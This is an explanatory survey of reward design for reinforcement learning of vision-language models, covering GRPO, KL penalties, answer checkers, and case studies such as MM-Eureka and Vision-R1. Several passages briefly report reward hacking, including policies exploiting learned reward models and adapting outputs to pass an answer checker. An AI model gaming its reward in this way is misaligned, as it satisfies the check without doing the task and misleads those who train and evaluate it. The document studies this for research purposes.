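# Rule-based rewards and learned reward models in reinforcement learning for multimodal reasoning

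## How a reward trains a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text in reply. In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, each response receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from fixed code that, for instance, compares the model's answer with a stored one, or from a second model trained to judge responses. Related methods skip the score and train directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The developer's choice among these methods largely determines which tasks the training can cover and which mistakes it will reinforce.

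*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the common three-part design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one per patch; a small network called the projector maps each vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings; and the language model reads the mapped patches along with the question, as if all of it were text. The newest large model families are not clearly divided into these parts. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards pretraining one network on text, images and video together, though most of these networks still output only text. Text output is convenient for rewards because a count is written as a digit and a bounding box as four coordinates, which a short program can read.

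The model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The same image and question therefore produce different outputs on different tries, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each output sampled from it a response. In a response, the policy usually writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, and then gives a final answer. The training data pair every image and question with a reference answer. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes a policy that puts its reasoning between a pair of tags and its final answer in a marked box, where code can find the answer and compare it with the reference.

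The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text. For each question the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and the reward function scores them, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, which is how far the reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations:

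$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the image shows a car park, the question is how many of the cars are red, and the stored answer is 3. The policy generates eight responses. Two end in 3 and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones, with the advantages as weights.

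With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of correct responses. A correct response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one response in eight is correct, it gets +2.65. If six are correct, each gets +0.58 and each of the two wrong ones gets −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore carry the most weight per response.

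Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. If a response reaches the correct count of 3 by missing one red car and counting a red van instead, the tokens containing those errors still get an advantage of +1.73. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats this credit-assignment problem as inherent in any reward based only on the outcome.

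The group's mean replaces the value model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm. PPO trains this model to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each response against the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the predictions must be accurate at every token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the value model reduces the sets of weights in memory from three to two. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, compares each response with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the car-park example, it would give +0.86 and −0.29.

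*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers have proposed removing it for that reason. However, removing it gives less weight to questions with one success among many failures, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of GRPO. Every advantage is then 0, and the computation that went into the eight responses produces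 no training signal.

On hard questions, all the responses in a group often get the same reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a question that the policy gets right 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of 8, 44% of groups of 16 and 4% of groups of 64. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and the later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 8 to train vision-language models to locate objects, but its reward was the overlap between two boxes, which takes any value from 0 to 1 and seldom ties. A reward for correct formatting can also break a tie, but when every answer is wrong, it teaches the policy only how to format its responses.

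The same arithmetic magnifies small differences. If a judging model scores four responses at 7.1 and four at 7.2, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the responses were right and half wrong. This happens whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or noise in the judge's scores.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Left to the reward alone, the policy could drift anywhere that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

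$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(q, o) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the image and question, $o$ a response sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $R$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how differently two models spread probability over the same outputs, and is zero when they agree. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that training on human preferences and training on rule checks share this objective. They differ mainly in where $R$ comes from and how the optimisation proceeds.

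GRPO puts the advantage in place of the raw reward and applies the penalty token by token. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes this much to the objective:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The algorithm averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, and adjusts the policy to maximize the result.

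The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that produced the sample. It starts at 1. Once an update has moved it beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, the clip removes any gain from moving it further. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round of sampling, so the clip had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* split each round into 16 small batches and set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit, for the first stage of reinforcement learning. It reports that a tighter clip cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a looser one risked instability.

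The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from a single token. It equals $x - \log x - 1$, where $x = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token, and is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the term is $0.5 + 0.69 - 1 \approx 0.19$, or less than 0.01 when multiplied by a typical $\beta$ of 0.04.

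The value of $\beta$ varies between papers, and some omit the penalty entirely. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but only 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With a moving reference, the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. Shen and colleagues used 0.04 for finding the one object that a phrase describes and 0 for detecting every object in a list of categories. Two papers on variants of GRPO, *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave the penalty out, the first for simplicity and to save memory.

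Dropping the penalty makes some sense when a rule supplies the reward. The penalty is traditionally used to stop the policy from over-optimising a learned reward model, and an exact check of the answer gives the policy less to exploit. But drift from the starting model can still do damage. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI trained text models on rule checks with a range of values of $\beta$, and found that more drift usually meant a lower average across its whole set of benchmarks. In one group of runs, however, the largest drift came with the highest average.

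### Three sources of feedback

*Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a deterministic function checks the response and gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. (The fixed reward was 10, but under GRPO its size would make no difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor.) *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses predefined rules to compute verifiable rewards for image tasks, with no separate model trained on preferences. Its rules include graded scores, such as box overlap, as well as right-or-wrong checks. A rule-based reward takes very little compute and anyone can inspect the rule, but it needs a reference answer and cannot account for anything the code does not check.

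A learned reward model is trained on judgements of quality and then scores or ranks the policy's responses. Some reward models output only a number, while a generative reward model, or judge, gives its verdict as text, often after reasoning about it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys both designs and finds that generative reward models are easier to interpret and generalise better to unfamiliar data. A reward model can score an image description, for which no single correct text exists, but it only approximates the judgement people want. As training changes the policy, its responses move away from the examples that the reward model learned from, and the reward model has to extrapolate. The policy may then get higher rewards without doing the task any better, which is called reward hacking.

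The third option replaces the reward with a **preference loss**. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, computes a training loss from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In its basic form, DPO doesn't sample groups of responses or compute advantages during training, so it is stable and needs little compute. But Pan and colleagues point out that the pairs are fixed in advance, so the feedback does not adapt to the mistakes that the policy makes later in training.

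### From preference training to R1-style training

The first rewards used to train vision-language models came from human preferences. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or statements that the image does not support. Crowdworkers picked the response with fewer hallucinations from each pair, and 10,000 of these comparisons cost about $3,000. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used it to train the vision-language model using PPO with a KL penalty.

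In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues added human-written captions of the image to its input for comparison with the response. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, they also subtracted a penalty whenever the response contradicted the known answer, so a small rule-based reward was already in use in 2023. They reported a 60% improvement over other models on their own hallucination benchmark.

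*RLHF-V* (2023) instead used a variant of DPO. Annotators corrected the hallucinated parts of a response, and the loss gave extra weight to the corrections. The dataset was even smaller, with 5,700 examples according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023). Most reinforcement learning for vision-language models had similar aims until 2025. Liu and colleagues note that researchers used it to reduce hallucination and match human preferences, and seldom to improve reasoning or perception.

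The change from learned reward models to rule-based rewards came from work on text models. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which kept GRPO but based the reward on reasoning tasks on two equally weighted rule checks, added together, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that received no worked examples before reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

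In the best-known case for rule-based rewards, DeepSeek's researchers explained that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and take substantial compute to retrain. The final model is also an early example of combining rules with learned rewards. It trained on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the preference reward risked hacking.

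Multimodal versions followed within weeks. According to Shen and colleagues, R1-V applied GRPO to counting objects, and its 3-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 72 billion. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) applied GRPO directly to a 2-billion-parameter base model without instruction tuning, using questions about spatial relations. MM-Eureka and Vision-R1 brought rule-based rewards to visual mathematics, and Visual-RFT brought them to detection and classification. Most of the first multimodal projects concentrated on mathematics, where a problem usually has one known answer and the rule can be very short. By 2026, Li and colleagues were calling GRPO-style rule-based training the strongest recent trend in refining vision-language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) described verifiable rewards as the dominant approach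 for reasoning models in general.

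## Checking the final answer against a known one

To give an exact-match reward, the code has to find the final answer in the response and check whether it equals the reference. Either step can go wrong.

### From response to score

*ARS-VLM* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models by random search, specifies a checker for school mathematics problems with images. The prompt tells the policy to put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. The code then does the following:

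1. It finds the last complete box in the response. A response without one gets 0, however good its reasoning.
2. It rewrites the boxed answer and the reference in a standard form, so that different LaTeX commands for the same symbol don't count as different answers.
3. It compares the two. The response gets 1 if the strings are identical, if both are numbers and nearly equal, or if the option letter is right on a multiple-choice question.

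Only the last box counts, so the policy can correct itself partway through at no cost, and it gains nothing by boxing several guesses.

The checker counts an answer as "nearly equal" to the reference $a$ if it is within $\max(0.001,\ 0.001\,|a|)$ of it. For a reference of 12.5, the margin is 0.0125, which allows for ordinary rounding. For a reference of 2024, the margin is about 2, so the checker also accepts 2023 and 2026, even if the answer is a year.

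Many projects also give a format reward, which checks that the response has its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. Some add it to the accuracy reward, and others make correct formatting a condition for getting any reward. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, that a correct answer earns 1 and that correct formatting adds 0.5. If all eight follow the format, every reward and the mean rise by 0.5, so the advantages don't change. The format reward therefore has no effect once the policy has learned the format. If one of the two correct responses leaves out its tags, it still gets an advantage of +0.90 under the additive rule, but under the conditional rule it gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses.

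### Right answers that fail the check

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of a false rejection. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the problem is to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The reference answer is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is equal, but the exact-match rule rejected it because it was not a fraction. In a group of eight responses where one other gives the fraction and six are wrong, this response gets an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes its correct reasoning less likely.

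The same paper found that, on 500 text-only mathematics problems, the rule rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) lists other kinds of answers that can cause errors, including expressions such as 0.5π and quantities with units, such as "3 hours". A programmer can write a rule for each case, but only after someone has thought of it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checking errors and found that answer-matching rules fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these rules accept are correct, but the rules accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

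Many of these errors are easy to fix. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers to text mathematics problems without changing their meaning and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify, a widely used checking library from the company Hugging Face, accepted 79.9% in its default configuration and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions. Both configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures. Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for training. Still, two papers that report the same exact-match reward may have used rather different rewards.

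The effect on learning depends on whether the errors are random. Let $\rho^-$ be the chance that the checker rejects a correct answer and $\rho^+$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde r$ is the reward that the checker gives. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant $\rho^+$. What remains is the true difference between right and wrong answers, multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones has $J = 0.86$, so the policy mostly just learns a little more slowly.

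The policy can learn to avoid rejections that depend on notation, because they aren't random. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to append a box to their responses to pass Math-Verify, and one that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected English. That adaptation is harmless if it changes only notation, but the rejections can still lower final accuracy. In one study, accuracy was 51.8% with the rule's ordinary false rejections and 54.5% when a small model re-examined the rejected answers and restored the correct ones.

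### Wrong answers that pass

Answer-matching rules produce fewer false acceptances than false rejections, but false acceptances do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a code-generation experiment in which the policy scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. With $J$ held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

Multiple-choice questions are the obvious source of undeserved rewards. A policy that picks one of four options at random is right 25% of the time, so about 90% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one right answer ($1 - 0.75^8$). The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess, just as it would reinforce a sound solution. Some of this noise averages out over many questions, but it takes up training steps and leaves faulty reasoning in place.

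Questions with several correct options are harder to guess, but they also make it harder to get any reward. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a rule that gives the policy 1 for naming exactly the correct options, 0.2 for naming some of them and no wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. If A and C are correct, the answer "A" gets 0.2 and "A, B, C" gets 0. In a group with two partial answers and six failures, each partial answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if both were fully correct. The difference between 0.2 and 1 matters only when both rewards appear in the same group.

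Numerical tolerance can also let wrong answers through. One of Xin's four checkers allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all of them. An average error rate would hide the fact that this checker can't reliably verify large counts.

The reference answer may also be wrong, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a text-only study that inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. The policy's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this kind of training is robust to noise. Gupta and Joshi argue that the two results concern different errors.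 Randomly inverted rewards don't consistently favour any particular wrong answer, but a wrong reference that matches the model's typical mistake rewards that mistake every time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong in this second way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Mislabelled images seem more likely to produce this more damaging kind of error, because an annotator and a model can misread a diagram in the same way.

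### MM-Eureka

Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, chose their training data to limit false acceptances. They collected mathematics problems with images from Chinese textbooks and examination papers, translated them into English with a language model, and kept only fill-in-the-blank problems. They also confirmed that the checker, Math-Verify, could parse the reference answers. The resulting training set, MMK12, has 15,616 problems, of which 455 are at elementary, 9,776 at middle-school and 5,385 at high-school level.

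A response gets an accuracy reward of 1 if Math-Verify marks its answer correct and 0 otherwise. It gets a format reward of 0.5 if it uses the required tags and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer without the tags scores higher than a wrong one with them. Like DeepSeek, Meng and colleagues chose rules over a learned reward model to reduce reward hacking. They used GRPO, with eight responses per problem, to train the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba.

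They also discarded every problem on which the eight responses were all correct or all wrong. The filter counts only correct answers, so it removes an all-wrong group even when the responses differ in format. The remaining groups go into a buffer, and the policy updates only when the buffer is full. Without the filter, accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply and eventually approached zero, while the responses became much shorter.

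A group with equal rewards contributes no reward gradient whether or not it stays in the batch, so the filter probably prevents a collapse by replacing it with a group that does contribute. If 60% of groups have equal rewards, only about 51 problems in an unfiltered batch of 128 contribute a reward gradient, and that number changes as the policy improves. The filter keeps it at 128, but the policy then has to answer about 320 problems to fill the batch. Meng and colleagues say only that filtering ensures enough gradient information, and they show the collapse without isolating its cause.

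To compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, they trained the 7B model on the same problems in three ways. They tested each version on 2,000 separate multiple-choice questions in four school subjects. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58.4 | 45.4 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
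| Supervised, without worked solutions | 56.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 61.2 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, with worked solutions | 59.2 | 46.0 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 64.5 |

The training problems were all mathematics, so the gains in the other subjects came from transfer. Supervised training transferred too, reaching 63.2 in chemistry, 2 points below reinforcement learning. The two methods differed most in mathematics, where supervised training had almost no effect and reinforcement learning added 12.8 points. The supervised runs made ten passes over the data and may have overfit, so a shorter run might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a 12-point lead over training on worked solutions to the same problems is good evidence that a plain answer check can provide a lot of information.

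Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. The 7B model's score rose from 68.2 to 73.0 on MathVista, a broad test of math with images, but stayed at about 20 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The 32B model improved on MathVerse and WeMath, two other visual math tests, but its score fell from 40.1 to 34.4 on MathVision, a harder one.

The larger model was also harder to train. Its accuracy reward sometimes dropped suddenly to near zero, usually just after a spike in the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. GRPO's clip doesn't limit the effect of a high ratio when the advantage is negative, because GRPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which is then the unclipped one. Meng and colleagues capped the ratio at 3 in all their runs, but the 32B model still collapsed.

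Training on MMK12 alone also lowered the 32B model's score on MathVista's geometry problems from 74.0 to 56.7, even as its overall performance improved. Meng and colleagues then ran a second stage on about 2,000 problems that included a dedicated geometry dataset, and added a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). Training became stable and the geometry score recovered to 70.2, still below where it began. The second stage changed both the data and the penalty, so the recovery can't be credited to either one alone. The rule worked correctly throughout, but rewarding right answers on one mix of problems does nothing to preserve skills that those problems seldom require.

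### Problems that stayed unsolved

Meng and colleagues sampled eight responses from the 32B model to each mathematics test question, both before and after training. Accuracy improved considerably on questions the original model had answered correctly at least once, but the number of questions with no correct response hardly changed. In their view, training improved how the model reasons with knowledge it already had and added little new knowledge.

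This is roughly as expected, since the policy never trains on groups without a correct response. But the test questions weren't in the training set, so the result also means that what the policy learned on other problems didn't carry over to them.

Eight samples are too few to establish that a model *cannot* solve a problem. A question it gets right 5% of the time will look unsolved in about two thirds of eight-sample tests. But these were multiple-choice questions, and if there were four options, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. So on many of the unsolved questions, the model must be confidently reaching the same wrong option. Reinforcing correct answers is unlikely to help much there, because the model produces so few.

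Researchers usually study this limit using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 rises while pass@k for large $k$ stays the same, or falls as rarer approaches disappear from the policy's responses. This fall is called pass@k inversion, a term used in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026).

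More recent work on vision-language models suggests that an outcome reward can turn a very rare success into a routine one, provided that the policy sometimes finds it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) trained models with GRPO on tasks that take several steps of interaction. On one of them, EzPoints, the success rate rose from 1.56% to 81.25%. At 1.56%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 12% of the time, so a typical problem would have looked unsolvable after eight attempts. But each rare success gets a very large advantage, and as successes become more common, more groups provide a training signal.

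Perception may be a firmer limit than reasoning. *BabyVision* (2026) tests basic visual skills that are hard to put into words. Its researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length and trained it on similar tasks, using rules to check its answers. The model's score on the benchmark rose 4.8 points from 13.1%. The training helped less with visual tracking, which means following something continuously through an image. The researchers' explanation is that this kind of training works mainly by encouraging longer and better-organised reasoning in text, which doesn't help much if the model misreads the picture.

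The gains can also be sensitive to wording. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that paraphrasing the question or changing the prompt template lowered the average accuracy of GRPO-trained vision-language models by about 3%. Their modified method kept the loss to 1% or less. The 3% loss is modest next to the gains in *MM-Eureka*, but it would cancel a good part of the smaller improvements that papers in this area often report.

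### Vision-R1 and the case for a cold start

*Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) started from the same 7B model as Meng and colleagues but reported much weaker results from reinforcement learning alone. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with equal rewards for format and answer, raised the model's average over three benchmarks only from 49.6 to 50.7. The model gained 5.9 points on MathVerse but lost 5.3 on MM-Math, a harder set. It also failed to develop the long, self-correcting reasoning that DeepSeek had reported for text.

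Their remedy was a cold start, meaning supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. They wanted examples from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons well but can't see images, so they converted each image into text:

- A large vision-language model received the image, the question and the answer, and wrote a caption and some draft reasoning.
- The same model received the image and question again along with that draft, and wrote a detailed description covering whatever the question required.
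- DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the description alone.
- Huang and colleagues kept the reasoning traces that ended in the reference answer, removed illogical ones by rule, and paired the rest with the original images.

The draft reasoning matters because a plain caption often omits the relevant detail. In one example, a caption described a bar chart of infant mortality without giving the values, so DeepSeek-R1 guessed. The final dataset has 200,000 examples, produced without human annotators. The word "Wait", a rough marker of self-correction, appears 585,719 times. It appears 2,300 times in an earlier dataset of 100,000 examples and 1,122 times in another of 260,000.

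The cold start alone lowered the model's average score to 44.5. Its responses averaged 3,566 tokens, compared with 1,285 for the model trained only by reinforcement learning. It had learned to reason at length, as DeepSeek-R1 does, but its correct responses were mostly the shorter ones, a problem Huang and colleagues call overthinking.

They then ran reinforcement learning with a stricter reward, which gives 1 only if the format and the answer are both right. They no longer needed to reward format separately because the model had already learned it from the examples. They limited responses to 4,000 tokens for the first 100 steps, sampling 16 responses per question, and to 8,000 tokens for the next 100, sampling 8. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer cannot earn the reward, so the limit penalizes long reasoning.

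Here are the main ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the recipe:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MM-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.1 | 46.7 | 34.1 | 49.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 28.8 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only, staged limits | 71.3 | 50.9 | 33.1 | 51.8 |
| Cold start without reasoning traces, staged limits | 68.7 | 32.0 | 18.9 | 39.8 |
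| Cold start, 16,000-token limit throughout | 70.3 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| Cold start, 4,000-token limit throughout | 72.6 | 51.4 | 39.0 | 54.3 |
| Cold start, 4,000 then 8,000 (Vision-R1) | 73.5 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 55.4 |

The cold start and the length limit depend on each other. Staged limits add only 1.1 points without a cold start, and a cold start followed by training with a loose limit ends up below the base model. Starting with a tight limit adds 6.6 points, and relaxing it later adds another 1.1. Huang and colleagues chose each ablation's best checkpoint from the last 50 steps by benchmark score, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. The reasoning traces are also necessary, since supervised training on the same questions without them, followed by the same reinforcement learning, gave the worst result.

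Cutting off long responses introduces errors into the reward because some of them would have reached the right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence from text models that penalising truncated responses acts as noise. Leaving those responses out of the update helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long. Vision-R1 still benefited from cutting off long responses, presumably because they were wrong so often.

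With the full recipe, the 7B model scored 73.5 on MathVista, up from 68.1 and just below the 73.9 of OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model. MM-Eureka's 7B model reached 73.0 without any cold start, which is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning alone can't work on a model of this size. The two projects used different data. Huang and colleagues' 10,000 problems included WeMath, which is entirely multiple-choice, and they don't describe filtering out tied groups. Either difference might partly explain their weak result with reinforcement learning alone. The case for a cold start is stronger on MM-Math, where Vision-R1 gained 6.1 points over the base model and reinforcement learning alone lowered the score.

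### Where exact match is too strict

Exact matching works less well when the answer is a name or a phrase. Liu and colleagues studied such answers in Visual-RFT++ (November 2026), which extends their earlier work on visual perception to models that use tools. In their search task, the model answers a question about an image by looking up several facts on the web. In their coding task, the model receives an image that has been rotated, darkened, blurred or otherwise degraded, and can write Python code to repair or crop it before answering.

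For the final answer they used F1, a measure of how many words two strings share. If $P$ is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the reference is "Lake Victoria". The answer "Lake Victoria in Uganda" has precision $P = 0.5$ and recall $R = 1$, so its F1 score is 0.67, while exact match would give it 0. The weakness of F1 is that the wrong answer "Lake Tanganyika" gets 0.5 for sharing the word "Lake".

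Liu and colleagues trained the same 7B model with each reward and measured the results on both scales.

| Task | Reward in training | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None (base model) | 53.49 | 46.67 |
| Search | Exact match | 56.30 | 47.33 |
| Search | F1 | 63.77 | 55.33 |
| Coding | None (base model) | 32.12 | 21.50 |
| Coding | Exact match | 46.68 | 31.50 |
| Coding | F1 | 50.68 | 34.50 |

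Training on F1 produced better F1 scores than training on exact match, as expected, but surprisingly it also produced better exact-match scores. On the search task, which had 150 test questions, the exact-match reward led to a gain equivalent to one more correct answer, compared with 13 for the F1 reward. Repeating the runs with three random seeds gave almost the same averages, with standard deviations of about 1 point.

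The most plausible reason is that exact match produces more tied groups. Search had only 20 training examples, and whenever all eight responses in a group failed the exact match, the policy learned nothing about its answers from that group. F1 usually still ranks such responses. The advantage on exact match was smaller in the coding task, which had 1,200 training examples (3 points, compared with 8 in search), though other differences between the tasks could also explain this.

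The policy also needs some reward for the steps before the final answer. Liu and colleagues apply GRPO to each turn separately and score only the response at that turn. A search query gets a score for how similar it is in meaning to a reference query, as measured by a small pretrained language model. Code gets a flat reward of 1, whatever it contains. They tried several alternatives for the code reward:

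| Reward for writing code | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 32.12 | 21.50 |
| No reward | 35.64 | 23.50 |
| 1 for any code | 50.68 | 34.50 |
| 1 if the code runs | 51.31 | 34.00 |
| Similarity to reference code | 28.37 | 19.50 |

A flat reward for writing any code raised F1 by 15 points, plausibly because it keeps the update from discouraging tool use. In a group of first turns, some responses might write code to straighten the image while others answer immediately. Without a code reward, the responses with code get 0 for accuracy and an immediate answer gets perhaps 0.3 for a partial match, so the update favors answering immediately. With the flat reward, the responses with code get 1 and the preference reverses. Requiring the code to run made little difference, probably because 98.5% of the trained model's code ran anyway.

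Rewarding similarity to a reference program made the policy perform worse than the untrained model. Code can repair a photograph in many ways, so a correct program can look very different from the reference. A response that righted an upside-down image with two quarter-turns would get a lower reward than one that copied most of the reference but rotated the image by the wrong angle. In preliminary experiments with strict rewards for correct code, Liu and colleagues also found that the policy settled on a few fixed solutions, which generalised poorly to other kinds of image.

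## Scoring boxes, points and labels by rule

An answer about where something is in an image can be nearly right. Two annotators who draw a box around the same dog will disagree by a few pixels, so exact match would give almost every response 0. Rules for boxes therefore usually give partial credit. Their designers have to decide how much credit a rough box gets and how to score a response when the image contains several objects, and the second decision has mattered more in the experiments so far.

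### Overlap as a reward

IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the reference box is [100, 100, 300, 300], the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners, and the policy outputs [150, 100, 350, 300]. Each box covers 40,000 square pixels. They share a region 150 pixels wide and 200 high, or 30,000 square pixels, and together they cover 50,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the policy's box were 20 pixels too far to the right instead of 50, the IoU would be 36,000/44,000, or about 0.82.

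The same pixel error lowers IoU more for a small object. Shifting a 40-pixel-wide box sideways by 20 pixels gives an IoU of 0.33. IoU is also 0 for any box that doesn't overlap the reference, no matter how far away it is, so responses that all miss the object get the same score.

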